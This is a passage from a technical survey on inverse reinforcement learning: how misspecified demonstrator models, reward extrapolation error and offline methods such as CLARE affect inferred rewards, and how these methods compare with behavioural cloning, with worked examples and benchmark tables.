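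A divergence of 0.02 allows a parameter error of 0.2 if $c=1$, and of 2 if $c=0.01$. When $c$ is small, behaviour barely depends on the reward, as with the large penalty weights $q$ in the one-variable control example. Log-concavity can also fail in simple tasks. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid where moving up is optimal if the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

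For finite tasks, they also bound the divergence itself in proportion to the error in the discount factor or in the demonstrator's beliefs. These bounds are very loose. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and $\gamma=0.95$, a total error of 0.01 in the believed transition probabilities gives a bound of 32, which is too large to be informative.

Their experiments give a better idea of typical errors:

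- **Grid worlds.** Simulated demonstrators chose between a safe waypoint and a more valuable goal beyond lava. Some underestimated the 30% chance of slipping in a wrong direction, and others discounted too heavily.
- **Continuous Lunar Lander.** The state had eight variables and the action two. The learner had to infer the horizontal position of the landing pad from demonstrators who misjudged the engines' power or had not finished learning the task.
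- **Human players.** Ten people played Lunar Lander with discrete actions. They often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before reaching the pad. Hong and colleagues cloned a policy from the pooled recordings, treated it as the true human policy, and moved the assumed model from near-optimal play towards it in steps.

In all three experiments, small divergences went with small reward errors. This is encouraging for continuous control, but each experiment had only one unknown reward parameter. The human test was also certain to end with an accurate model, because its last step used the cloned policy itself. It shows that the reward estimate improved as the test progressed, but not how accurate a model built without those recordings would be.

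### Which wrong assumptions are harmless?

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) asked when the inferred reward still ranks policies correctly, or at least has the right optimal policies. They studied tasks with finitely many states and actions, and assumed that the learner knows the demonstrator's policy exactly.

A soft-optimal or Boltzmann-rational learner that assumes the wrong temperature gets the size of the reward wrong but ranks all policies correctly, so the mistake is harmless by this standard. In the two-goal example, a learner that assumed a temperature of 0.2 instead of 0.1, and was right about everything else, would infer that the far goal is worth 2.9 instead of 2. It would still rank the far goal first, although the wrong value could matter if the distances changed.

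The Boltzmann-rational model tolerates much larger departures from its assumptions if the learner needs only the optimal policies. The demonstrator may follow any rule that gives every action some probability and the best action the most. For example, a demonstrator who picks the best of three actions 40% of the time and each of the others 30% of the time, whatever the stakes, misleads the learner about how much the choices matter but not about which is best. A learner that assumes perfect optimality has no such tolerance. The soft-optimal model's tolerance is between the two, because a soft-optimal expert does not always take the best action most often.

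Errors in the discount factor or the dynamics are more serious. Skalse and Abate prove that, for almost any natural model of the demonstrator, neither the ranking of policies nor the optimal policies are then guaranteed to be right. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that even a small error can give a very different ranking, contrary to what they presumed in 2022. They measure the distance between two rewards as 0 if they rank all policies the same way, 1 if they rank them in opposite ways, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. However small the error in the discount factor or the dynamics, the distance between the learned reward and the true one cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5.

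Suppose a demonstrator is offered a loan that pays 98.5 now and requires a repayment of 100 at the next step. If their discount factor is $\gamma=0.98$, the loan is worth $98.5-98=0.5$, so they accept. With $\gamma=0.99$ it is worth $98.5-99=-0.5$, so a learner that assumes 0.99 has to infer a reward for borrowing itself to explain the choice. For any two different discount factors, however close, some loan is attractive under one and unattractive under the other. If the loan is large enough, this difference in value outweighs all the other rewards. Reward shaping moves rewards between time steps in the same way.

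Skalse and Abate illustrate wrong dynamics with a slippery grid, where an attempt to move right leads straight right or to either diagonal with equal probability. A reward of 1 for each of these outcomes has the same average as a reward of −1 for straight right and 2 for each diagonal. The two rewards therefore can't be told apart from behaviour on the slippery grid, but without slipping, the first favours moving right and the second penalises it.

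Even with the right model, small errors in the estimated policy can reverse the inferred ranking of policies. If $R$ is any nontrivial reward, an expert with reward $0.001R$ and one with $-0.001R$ act almost identically but rank all policies in opposite orders. Fixing the reward's size doesn't help, because nearly all of that size can come from shaping terms that don't affect behaviour.

These are worst cases over all possible rewards, so they don't contradict the experiments of Hong and colleagues. In the two-goal example, an error of 0.01 in the discount factor changed the inferred worth only from 2 to 1.77, because the learner could adjust only one number and could not move rewards between steps. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the set of rewards can remove their negative results, as long as the true reward remains in the set. A neural-network reward over a continuous state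 space can vary in far more ways than the position of a landing pad, so experiments with one parameter are weak evidence about it.

### Can behaviour separate preferences from irrationality?

An obvious response is to infer the demonstrator's biases along with the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), argue that behaviour alone can't achieve this. They describe a person as a pair consisting of a reward $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns any reward into a policy. The learner observes only the resulting policy, $\pi=p(R)$. The same policy also results from very different pairs:

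- a fully rational planner with a reward for doing exactly what $\pi$ does;
- a planner that ignores rewards and always outputs $\pi$, with a reward of zero;
- a planner that treats every reward as its opposite, with the reward $-R$.

The last pair describes someone who wants the opposite of what the expert wants and always fails to get it. It predicts the same behaviour as the original pair in every environment, so observing the expert under several dynamics can't rule it out, though it can resolve the ambiguity from reward shaping.

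Preferring the simplest explanation is not enough to identify the true planner and reward, because reversing both adds almost nothing to the length of the description. The other two pairs may be simpler than the true one, since they leave out either the person's biases or the person's goals. Skalse and Abate summarise the result by saying that a learner that favours jointly simple explanations cannot learn both a reward and a behavioural model from one dataset.

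The argument doesn't rule out inference based on further assumptions, and quite weak ones can exclude the absurd pairs. For example, assuming that people choose what they prefer more often than what they don't rules out the reversed planner. The assumption behind the Boltzmann result, that the best action is the most likely, is only slightly stronger. But these assumptions can't come from the demonstrations, and real people sometimes violate them, as the players did when they crashed the lander even though they didn't prefer crashing.

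Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied an assumption of this kind to continuous control. They infer the reward and the expert's beliefs about the dynamics together. An action may look attractive to the expert because it earns a high reward or because the expert is too optimistic about its consequences, and the choice of action alone doesn't show which. Wei and colleagues therefore choose the reward and the believed dynamics $\hat P$ to maximise the average of

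$$\log\hat\pi(a\mid s)+\kappa\log\hat P(s'\mid s,a)$$

over the recorded transitions, where $\hat\pi$ is the soft-optimal policy for that reward and those beliefs. The second term favours beliefs that predict what actually happened. A large weight $\kappa$ amounts to assuming that the expert understands the environment well. Wei and colleagues write that this eases the problem "to some extent". It can't settle what the expert believes about states outside the data, because the second term includes only recorded transitions.

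### What economists need to estimate beliefs

Economists face the same problem when they infer preferences from sequences of choices. Rawat and Rust (2026) review both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and explain why behaviour alone can't determine rewards, beliefs and the discount factor. In a task with 10 states and 5 actions, the policy leaves 10 degrees of freedom in the reward even if everything else is known. Unknown beliefs about transitions add 450 independent probabilities, and an unknown discount factor adds one more parameter.

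The usual solution is to assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the true transition probabilities. Economists can then estimate those beliefs from a large enough record of what happened after each action. The assumption rules out mistakes such as underestimating inertia. Inverse methods that use recorded next states in place of the expert's beliefs make the same assumption, even if they never estimate the dynamics.

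Economists often fix the discount factor in advance, although the choice can change the estimated rewards considerably, as it did with the records of illness and work. Rawat and Rust cite two ways to estimate the factor instead. One combines rational expectations with restrictions on the reward, and the other uses experts with different planning horizons.

To estimate beliefs that may be wrong, economists need a task in which they already know the reward. Rawat and Rust give the example of Anderson and colleagues' 2025 study of professional tennis players. We can reasonably assume that a server wants to win the game, so the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The researchers can then use the directions in which players serve at each score to infer how players think their choice affects their chance of winning. Even with a known reward, the researchers had to restrict the form these beliefs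 could take.

A learner could measure people's biases in a task where the reward is known, then correct for them where it is unknown, provided the biases carry over. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tested a related approach, learning the biases and the reward in separate steps. Skalse and Abate report that Shah's team ran into significant practical difficulties. According to Hong and colleagues, the team concluded that learning biases without prior knowledge is difficult.

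## What does an error in the inferred reward do to the policy trained on it?

In the second stage of inverse reinforcement learning, a planner computes the policy that maximizes the inferred reward. The effect of errors in that reward depends on their size and on whether a policy can reach the states where they are largest.

### The planning bound

Suppose the inferred reward $\hat r$ is within $e$ of the true reward $r$ for every state and action. Over a whole run, the two discounted totals for any fixed policy then differ by at most $e/(1-\gamma)$. Write $J_r(\pi)$ for the total that policy $\pi$ earns under reward $r$, $\pi^*$ for the best policy under $r$, and $\hat\pi$ for the best policy under $\hat r$. The loss splits into three parts:

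$$J_r(\pi^*)-J_r(\hat\pi)=\big[J_r(\pi^*)-J_{\hat r}(\pi^*)\big]+\big[J_{\hat r}(\pi^*)-J_{\hat r}(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[J_{\hat r}(\hat\pi)-J_r(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The first and last brackets are at most $e/(1-\gamma)$ each. The middle one cannot be positive, because $\hat\pi$ is optimal for $\hat r$. The loss is therefore at most

$$\frac{2e}{1-\gamma}.$$

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) uses the same argument for models with errors in both rewards and dynamics. With $e=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the bound is 2. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible total is 100, so the loss is at most 2% of that total.

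The bound can be reached. Suppose an agent has to choose between a place with a reward of 0.52 per step and one with a reward of 0.50. If the first reward is estimated 0.01 too low and the second 0.01 too high, both appear to be 0.51. A planner that breaks the tie by choosing the second place loses 0.02 at every step, or 2 in total.

Even a large error in the reward can do little damage if behaviour barely depends on the misestimated weight. In the earlier system $x_{t+1}=x_t+u_t$ with cost $qx^2+u^2$, overestimating the motor's strength by 5% led the learner to infer $q=14.7$ instead of 8.1. An agent that plans with this $q$ and the correct dynamics uses $u=-0.94x$ instead of $u=-0.9x$, and its true total cost is only 0.2% above the minimum.

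### How a planner finds the overestimated states

The bound requires a limit on the error everywhere. In a continuous space, the learner at best knows that the error is small on average over the expert's states. Suppose this average is $\bar e$, the expert is optimal, and the planned policy takes no action in any state more than $C$ times as often as the expert. The first bracket is then at most $\bar e/(1-\gamma)$ and the last at most $C\bar e/(1-\gamma)$, so the loss is at most

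$$\frac{(1+C)\,\bar e}{1-\gamma}.$$

For $\bar e=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the bound is 2 if $C=1$ and 51 if $C=50$. No finite $C$ exists if the planned policy visits states the expert never visited, and an ordinary planner does not try to keep $C$ small.

For example, suppose an agent chooses its position $x$ on a track at every step, and the true reward is $-x^2$. The expert stays near the centre, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The learner infers

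$$\hat r(x)=-x^2+0.5x^3 .$$

The average error over the expert's positions is only 0.0008. If that were the largest error, the agent could lose at most 0.16 in total with $\gamma=0.99$. But the error grows with the cube of the distance from the centre, so the outcome depends on how far the track extends.

| Track | Largest error | Position the planner chooses | True loss per step |
|---|---|---|---|
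| −1 to 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −1.9 to 1.9 | 3.4 | 0 | 0 |
| −2.1 to 2.1 | 4.6 | 2.1 | 4.4 |
| −3 to 3 | 13.5 | 3 | 9 |

On the longest track, the agent loses almost 900 in total. At $x=-3$ the error is just as large, but there the inferred reward is too low, so the planner avoids a place it should avoid anyway. An overestimate does harm only when it is larger than the place's true disadvantage. If the learner had inferred $0.25x^3$ instead of $0.5x^3$, the planner would have stayed at the centre of all four tracks, even though the average error on the expert's positions would have fallen only from 0.0008 to 0.0004.

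Random errors can also mislead a planner if it has enough regions to choose from. Suppose one region's true reward is 0.3 higher than that of every other region, and each region's estimated reward has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. With 100 regions, the best region has the highest estimate about two times in three. With 10,000 regions, as in the cart and pole with ten bins per coordinate, it has the highest estimate only about one time in five.

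More computation does not remove the effect of errors in an inferred reward. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) analysed REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that improves a policy from sampled runs. If each reward contains fresh noise with a mean of zero, the updates are still correct on average, and more runs reduce the extra variance, but a systematic bias in the reward does not average out. Errors in an inferred reward are systematic because the same state and action get the same wrong reward every time.

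Value functions have a similar problem. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) reports that a learned $Q$-function is unconstrained outside the range of recorded actions, where its errors can grow unchecked.

### CLARE and reward extrapolation error

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CLARE*, named this problem *reward extrapolation error* and analysed it for *offline* inverse reinforcement learning, in which the learner has only a fixed log. Their log contains expert data and "diverse" data from a worse policy. The algorithm first fits a model of the dynamics to all the data. It then alternates between improving a policy inside the model and adjusting the reward to reduce

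$$Z\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{all data}}[\beta r]+Z\,\psi(r).$$

The first term lowers the reward wherever the current policy goes in the model. In the track example, once the policy moved to $x=3$, this term would reduce the inferred reward there. The second term raises the reward on expert data. The last term discourages extreme rewards, and $Z$ is a normalising constant. Maximum-entropy methods already contain the first two terms. CLARE adds the weights $\beta(s,a)$, which depend on how reliable the model is at each recorded state and action.

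To choose the weights, Yue and colleagues derived a bound on how much less reward per step the learned policy earns than the expert:

$$\text{loss}\;\le\;\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\times\text{model error}+2\times\text{distance from the expert data}+2\times\text{sampling error}.$$

The model error is the average total-variation distance between true and predicted next states along the policy's simulated runs. The other two terms compare how often each state and action occurs under the policy, in the expert data and under the expert. The learner can reduce the model error by staying in well-modelled regions and the second term by following the expert, but these aims conflict when the expert enters poorly modelled regions.

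The proof covers only finite state and action spaces, and the bound is very loose. With $\gamma=0.99$, a model error of 0.01 contributes 1.98 to the bound, although the loss cannot exceed 2. In continuous tasks, CLARE therefore uses a rule of thumb. It removes the weight of expert samples where the model's uncertainty exceeds a threshold $u$ and spreads that weight evenly over all samples below the threshold, expert or not.

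Yue and colleagues tested CLARE on four simulated robots with 10,000 recorded transitions per task.

| Task | Expert's score | CLARE, expert data only | CLARE, half expert and half medium | CLARE, half expert and half random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 5,010 | 4,991 | 3,613 | 2,874 |
| Hopper | 3,603 | 2,605 | 2,135 | 1,892 |
| Ant | 5,173 | 3,940 | 3,879 | 1,960 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,749 | 4,975 | 4,889 | 1,114 |

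CLARE had the best score of the six methods in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but on HalfCheetah it earned less than half the expert's score. The mixed datasets contain half as many expert samples, so the table doesn't show how much of the decline is due to the poor data. A baseline that combined maximum-entropy inference with a conservative planner scored between −525 and 114 throughout, which suggests a conservative planner alone is not enough. Lower values of $u$, which make CLARE more conservative, improved performance, although the effect varied between tasks. With up to 100,000 transitions, CLARE reached the expert's level on every task.

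### Does CLARE copy poor behaviour?

Agrawal and colleagues object that CLARE can imitate the worse policy when expert demonstrations are few or most of the transitions are low quality. They take this objection from *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2023).

The weights show how this could happen. Suppose there are 1,000 expert samples and 100,000 from a poor policy, and the model is uncertain at half of the expert samples but at none of the poor policy's. CLARE then spreads half of the expert's weight over 100,500 samples, 99.5% of which come from the poor policy. As a result, about half of the behaviour that the learned policy is meant to match comes from the poor policy.

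Zeng and colleagues reran CLARE with 5,000 expert samples and larger datasets from worse policies. The table shows the results with medium-quality data. The medium policy's own scores come from Yue and colleagues.

| Task | Expert | Medium policy | CLARE | Zeng and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,512 | 1,423 | 3,015 | 2,453 |
| Walker2d | 5,384 | 3,496 | 237 | 3,989 |
| HalfCheetah | 12,175 | 4,668 | 841 | 7,641 |

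These results only partly support the objection. CLARE did well on Hopper. It failed on the other two tasks, but it scored far below the medium policy there, so it cannot simply have copied that policy. Perhaps a policy that has to match a mixture of two gaits performs neither. The settings may also have suited CLARE badly, since Yue and colleagues, who tuned $u$ for each task, obtained 4,889 on HalfCheetah with equal amounts of expert and medium data.

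Zeng and colleagues fit the reward to the expert data alone and use the other data only to learn the dynamics. During planning, they subtract a penalty wherever the dynamics model is uncertain. With data that included both medium and expert behaviour, their method scored 11,231 on HalfCheetah.

### Later methods

Wei and colleagues replace the penalty with a pessimistic dynamics model. Their method learns a model in which the current policy does badly outside the data, so the policy gains nothing by going there. They report better results than earlier offline inverse methods on simulated robots.

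*SR-Reward* (2025) lowers the reward of artificial samples close to the demonstrations but outside them. Park (2025), in *BiCQL-ML*, does without a model of the dynamics and instead learns a conservative $Q$-function by adding the penalty

$$\log\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')}-Q(s,a)$$

for each recorded pair $(s,a)$. This lowers the values of actions that are not in the data. For a soft-optimal policy with a temperature of 1, it is also exactly the negative log-likelihood of the recorded action, so on expert data the same term makes the method cautious and fits it to the expert. With a single expert trajectory, Park's method did better than three imitation methods on three of four simulated robots. However, Park trained the final policies in the simulator itself, which let them practise outside the recorded data.

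*An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) also avoids fitting a transition model. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) fits one reward to data from several imperfect demonstrators, so it does not have to treat any of them as an expert.

It isn't clear which approach works best. Park did not compare the new method with CLARE or with the method of Zeng and colleagues, and the published tests differ in their data and in whether the final policy may be trained further in the environment. Too much caution can also harm the policy. *BC-IRL* (2023) analyses a navigation task in which a maximum-entropy reward was high only close to the demonstrated states, so it gave no useful guidance to an agent that started elsewhere.

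### Planning with estimated dynamics

An error in the dynamics can cost much more than an equal error in the reward. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, $\epsilon_R$ is the largest reward error, and $\epsilon_T$ is the largest sum of absolute errors in the next-state probabilities. The classical *simulation lemma* states that the estimated value of any fixed policy is off by at most

$$\frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

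With $\gamma=0.99$ and both errors equal to 0.01, the first term is 1 and the second is 49.5. Lobel and Parr show that this bound counts some errors repeatedly, because a simulated run that has already gone wrong cannot go wrong again in the same way. Their tightest possible bound is 33.8 in this case. The policy that is optimal for the wrong model can lose up to twice as much, or 68 out of a possible 100. If only the reward is wrong, it can lose up to 2.

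In a continuous space with deterministic dynamics, $\epsilon_T$ takes its maximum value of 2 whenever the predicted next state is even slightly off. Timor and colleagues therefore measure the distance $\epsilon_{\text{dyn}}$ between the true and predicted next states. If the dynamics, reward and policy change by at most $L_f$, $L_r$ and $L_\pi$ per unit change in their inputs, the error in a policy's value is at most

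$$\frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma L_r(1+L_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)\big(1-\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi)\big)}\,\epsilon_{\text{dyn}},$$

provided that $\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi)<1$. With $\gamma=0.99$, $L_f=0.5$, $L_r=1$ and $L_\pi=0.2$, the factor is 100 for reward errors and 293 for dynamics errors. The condition excludes many controlled systems. For the simplified pole with the expert $u=-0.6x$, the product is 1.74, although the expert halves every tilt. The formula ignores the fact that the push counteracts the tilt. In 525 simulated tasks that met the assumptions, the bound always held, but it was typically about 65 times larger than the actual error.

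An error in the dynamics model can also cancel the reward error it caused. If the learner that inferred $q=14.7$ plans with the same wrong motor strength, it recovers the expert's policy exactly. The reward error affects behaviour only when someone corrects the model or uses the reward elsewhere.

### Using the reward in a new environment

If the motor becomes ten times weaker, an agent that accounts for this but uses $q=14.7$ instead of 8.1 incurs a cost 3.7% above the minimum. With the original motor, the same error raised the cost by 0.2%. Each correction takes more effort with a weaker motor, so the balance between accuracy and effort matters more. This loss is in addition to any loss from reward ambiguity.

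Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied how to limit the effect of estimation error when a reward inferred in one environment is used to plan in another. The usual approach estimates the reward in the first environment and then treats it as known in the second, so a small error in the first environment's value estimates causes a proportional error in the second's. Hao and colleagues instead solve the equations for both environments together, which cancels this proportional effect and leaves the errors from estimating the two environments' dynamics. Tests in a simulator of sepsis treatment agreed with the theory.

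Their method still depends on the convention that selects one compatible reward. The old data must also cover the states and actions that the best policy would use in the new environment. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) needs a similar condition for its transfer guarantees. If a robot's best route in a new building passes through states missing from the old recordings, neither guarantee applies.

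## Is inverse reinforcement learning less sensitive than behavioural cloning?

When the two methods are compared, they often have different information. Behavioural cloning learns from recordings alone, whereas inverse reinforcement learning usually also uses known dynamics or practice in the environment. *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (Wu and Choudhury, 2024) classifies imitation methods by whether the learner has only recordings, can question an expert, or can use a simulator. If an inverse method does better than cloning, it may be because it has more information, not because it infers a reward.

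### Demonstrations plus interaction

The best case for the inverse method is a learner that can practise. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, analyse such a learner as one player in a game. The opponent looks for a reward function that distinguishes the learner's runs from the expert's, and the learner changes its policy until no candidate reward does so. Suppose that, for every candidate, the average reward per step differs by at most $\varepsilon$ between the two sets of runs. If the true reward is among the candidates, then over $H$ steps

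$$J(\pi_E)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\varepsilon H .$$

Behavioural cloning instead compares actions on the expert's states, which gives the familiar bound of order $\varepsilon H^2$. Swamy and colleagues give examples in which each bound is tight up to a constant. Neither bound depends on the number of states, so both hold in continuous spaces.

Practice reveals the difference between the two clones of the simplified pole model that held-out demonstrations could not distinguish. In a practice run of 50 steps, the mean squared tilt is about 0.000004 for the clone that corrects tilts, 0.15 for the one that ignores them, and zero for the expert. A learner that tries to match the expert's mean squared tilt will therefore reject the clone that ignores tilts. It can also learn to correct tilts by trying different pushes, so the demonstrations don't have to contain any corrections.

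However, $\varepsilon$ is the error rate on the expert's states in the quadratic bound and on the learner's own states in the linear one. Suppose a learner has a 10% chance of stepping off a cliff at the first of 100 steps and otherwise acts perfectly. Its mistake rate averaged over the expert's states is 0.001, but in its own runs it spends about 10% of all steps at the bottom of the cliff. It loses about 10 units of reward, which is both $0.001\times100^2$ and $0.1\times100$. The linear bound doesn't make this policy any better, but the error measured during training is 0.1 instead of 0.001, and the learner can be trained to reduce it.

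Whether that is easy depends on how much reward a mistake can lose. The analysis of DAgger measured this by $u$, the most that one mistake can lose if the expert acts afterwards. Swamy and colleagues call a task *recoverable* with constant $u$ if this limit holds for every candidate reward. A learner that can practise and also query the expert then loses at most order $\varepsilon uH$. This bound grows linearly with $H$ if the expert can undo any mistake in one step, but quadratically at the cliff, where $u$ is about $H$.

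Matching rewards doesn't remove this difficulty. Swamy and colleagues prove that, in unrecoverable tasks, a learner with a mistake rate of $\kappa$ can lose total reward of order $\kappa H^2$ even if it practises. To keep $\varepsilon$ fixed as the task length $H$ grows, the learner's mistake rate has to fall in proportion to $1/H$.

Practice can also take more computation than cloning. A tree with ten actions at each of seven levels has ten million paths. A learner that matches whole runs may have to search among them, while a clone makes seven separate choices among ten actions. Wu and Choudhury reduced this computation by mixing expert transitions into the practice data and using the expert's next action when estimating values. On four simulated robots, their learner reached 70% of the expert's score 2 to 18 times faster than an ordinary maximum-entropy method.

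In another experiment, the learner had "shaky hands", meaning that a random action replaced its choice 20% of the time. The demonstrations showed an expert descending a tree without a slip. One of the available actions led back up the tree. The clone had no data on what to do after a slip and didn't recover, while the inverse method learned to return to the expert's path. Even a perfect clone would fail here, because the disturbances come from outside the policy.

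On easier tasks, behavioural cloning and inverse reinforcement learning can differ mainly in how much data they need. In two simulated locomotion tasks, Swamy and colleagues found that cloning matched the expert once it had enough demonstrations. On one of them, HalfCheetah, their reward-matching method needed far fewer demonstrations.

### Demonstrations plus known dynamics

A learner that knows the dynamics can calculate the outcome of any policy without practising. Until recently, guarantees for such inverse methods shrank only as $1/\sqrt n$ with the number of demonstrations $n$. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, improved this to $1/n$ for continuous as well as finite states and actions. They assume a reward $\theta\cdot\phi(s,a)$ with $d$ known features, and choose the weights $\theta$ to minimise

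$$J^\star(\theta)-\theta\cdot\hat\phi_E .$$

$J^\star(\theta)$ is the highest total reward any policy can achieve under these weights, including a bonus for randomness proportional to the temperature $\lambda$. The vector $\hat\phi_E$ contains the expert's feature totals, averaged over the demonstrations. The demonstrations enter the calculation only through these $d$ averages.

The case of a single weight explains the fast rate. Near its minimum, the loss is approximately quadratic with curvature $h$. An error of $\Delta$ in the expert's average changes the slope of the loss by $\Delta$, which moves the minimum by $\Delta/h$ and raises the true loss by $\Delta^2/(2h)$. Since $\Delta$ is of order $1/\sqrt n$, the extra loss is of order $1/n$.

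If the dynamics are deterministic and the expert really is soft-optimal for some $\theta$, the square of $\Delta$ averages $\lambda h/n$. The extra loss is then $\lambda/(2n)$ per weight, however flat the bowl is. Dividing by $\lambda$ gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's trajectories and the learner's, which for $d$ weights is about

$$\frac{d}{2n}.$$

With 20 features and 1,000 demonstrations, the divergence is about 0.01, whether the state has four variables or forty. The error in the weight does depend on the curvature. For $\lambda=1$ and $n=1{,}000$, it is typically 0.03 if $h=1$ and 0.3 if $h=0.01$. The learner imitates equally well in both cases, so the reward can be sensitive to estimation error even when the behaviour is not, as with the large penalty weights $q$ in the one-variable control example.

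For this result to hold, the curvature must be positive in every direction, which rules out features that allow reward shaping, and the number of demonstrations must exceed a minimum that rises as the smallest curvature falls. With random dynamics, $d$ is replaced by a quantity that can be much larger. If no $\theta$ explains the expert, the learner approaches the best policy that the features allow, and more data doesn't shrink the remaining gap.

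The fast rate also applies to the divergence, not directly to lost reward. As with log-loss cloning of a stochastic expert, lost reward can shrink as slowly as the square root of the divergence. If the total reward lies between 0 and 1, a divergence of 0.01 allows a lost reward of roughly 0.05, ignoring constants.

For continuous states, the result means that difficulty can depend on the number of features instead of the number of state variables. Cloning can have the same benefit. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point out that it achieves the same $d/n$ rate if the logarithm of the expert's policy is linear in $d$ known features, up to normalisation. They also prove that cloning by maximum likelihood is equivalent to their inverse method when the candidate rewards are the copying rewards $\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)$. Leaving computation aside, the better method is the one whose model describes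 the expert more simply. A driver's preferences might be a weighted sum of five features while the resulting steering policy is very complicated. In another task, the policy might be simpler than the reward.

Knowing the dynamics does give the learner one advantage that a simple policy class can't. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that if the true reward is among the candidates, the learner loses at most twice its largest error, across all candidates, in estimating the expert's average total reward, plus a term for the randomness bonus. The learner doesn't need to be able to learn the expert's actions exactly, and the dynamics don't amplify the error, because the learner takes them into account when it plans. The exponential lower bounds for learners without knowledge of the dynamics therefore don't apply. In finite tasks, the known-dynamics algorithm of Rajaraman and colleagues likewise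 improved on cloning's quadratic growth.

These results are theoretical, with no experiments. They assume that the dynamics are known exactly and that someone has chosen suitable features. A neural-network reward has no fixed list of features, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave richer reward classes to future work.

### Demonstrations alone

In strictly batch imitation, the learner can't interact with the environment and isn't given its dynamics. *Strictly Batch Imitation Learning by Energy-based Distribution Matching* (2020) notes that most inverse and adversarial methods can't be used in this setting, because they must repeatedly run the learner's current policy.

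Some inverse methods avoid this by starting with a clone. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) first clones the expert by estimating its action probabilities, then computes a reward from their logarithms and an estimated $Q$-function. Any error in the clone passes into the reward, so this method can't be more accurate than its first step unless further assumptions correct the error.

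Other methods estimate the dynamics from the demonstrations, which can be worse than cloning. Suppose the simplified pole follows $x_{t+1}=1.1x_t+u_t$ and the expert uses $u=-0.6x$, so that every recorded tilt halves at each step, and the demonstrations start at various tilts. A linear clone learns $u=-0.6x$ exactly. But the model $x_{t+1}=0.62x_t+0.2u_t$ also fits the recordings exactly, because $0.62-0.2\times0.6=0.5$. A planner that uses this model to eliminate tilt chooses $u=-3.1x$. On the real pole, each tilt then becomes $1.1x-3.1x=-2x$, so it changes sign and doubles in size at every step. The planner fails even though the reward is right and the recordings are free of noise, because the expert never showed what a different push would do at the same tilt.

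A third group of methods trains the learner to match the expert's distribution of states and actions without letting it practise in the environment. One of these, ValueDICE, had outperformed cloning on simulated robots when given a single demonstration. *Rethinking ValueDice* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2022) found that this advantage came mostly from regularisation, which limits overfitting. With weight decay, a standard penalty on large network weights, cloning also came close to the expert's score.

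Li and colleagues argue that without interaction, distribution matching can reduce to cloning. The training objective contains only states that the expert visited, so it provides no guidance on what to do elsewhere. For finite tasks with one demonstration, they prove that the clone is the only optimal solution to one form of distribution matching. They conjecture that the same holds more widely. They also cite a lower bound for discounted tasks with finitely many states $\mathcal S$. For $m$ recorded steps, every offline method can lose at least order

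$$\min\left\{\frac{1}{1-\gamma},\;\frac{|\mathcal S|}{(1-\gamma)^2m}\right\},$$

which cloning matches up to logarithmic factors. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ corresponds to $H^2$ in a task with a fixed horizon. With continuous actions, the exponential lower bounds also cover inverse methods that have only demonstrations.

Extra recordings can break this tie even if they come from a poor policy. Chang, Uehara and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage*, fit a model of the dynamics to such recordings and then match the expert inside the model, with a penalty where the model is uncertain. For a class $\mathcal F$ of candidate costs between 0 and 1, the extra cost is, with high probability, at most

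$$8H^2\times\text{model error}+2H\sqrt{\frac{\log(2|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{2n_E}},$$

where $n_E$ is the number of expert samples and $\delta$ sets the confidence level. The model error is an average over the states and actions of the expert, so the extra recordings need to cover only those.

The factor $H^2$ now multiplies the model error, which easily collected recordings can reduce, while the term for scarce expert data grows only with $H$. For $H=100$, a model error of 0.001 still adds 80 to the bound, out of a possible 100. In practice, the method did much better than the bound suggests. On the simulated robot Humanoid, where cloning failed, it imitated the expert using 100 expert samples and a million transitions from a policy that earned 46% of the expert's reward.

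### The Markov balance equation

Agrawal and colleagues aim to avoid both the errors of cloning and those of reward inference. The method in the 2023 paper by Agrawal and colleagues, which uses demonstrations alone, relies on an identity they call the *Markov balance equation*. Suppose the expert is in state $s$ and takes action $a$. The probability that it next reaches $s'$ and takes $a'$ there is

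$$M(s',a'\mid s,a)=\pi_E(a'\mid s')\,P(s'\mid s,a).$$

The algorithm estimates $M$ and the dynamics $P$ with kernels. It then trains a neural-network policy $\pi_\theta$ to minimise the squared difference

$$\big[\hat M(s',a'\mid s,a)-\pi_\theta(a'\mid s')\,\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\big]^2,$$

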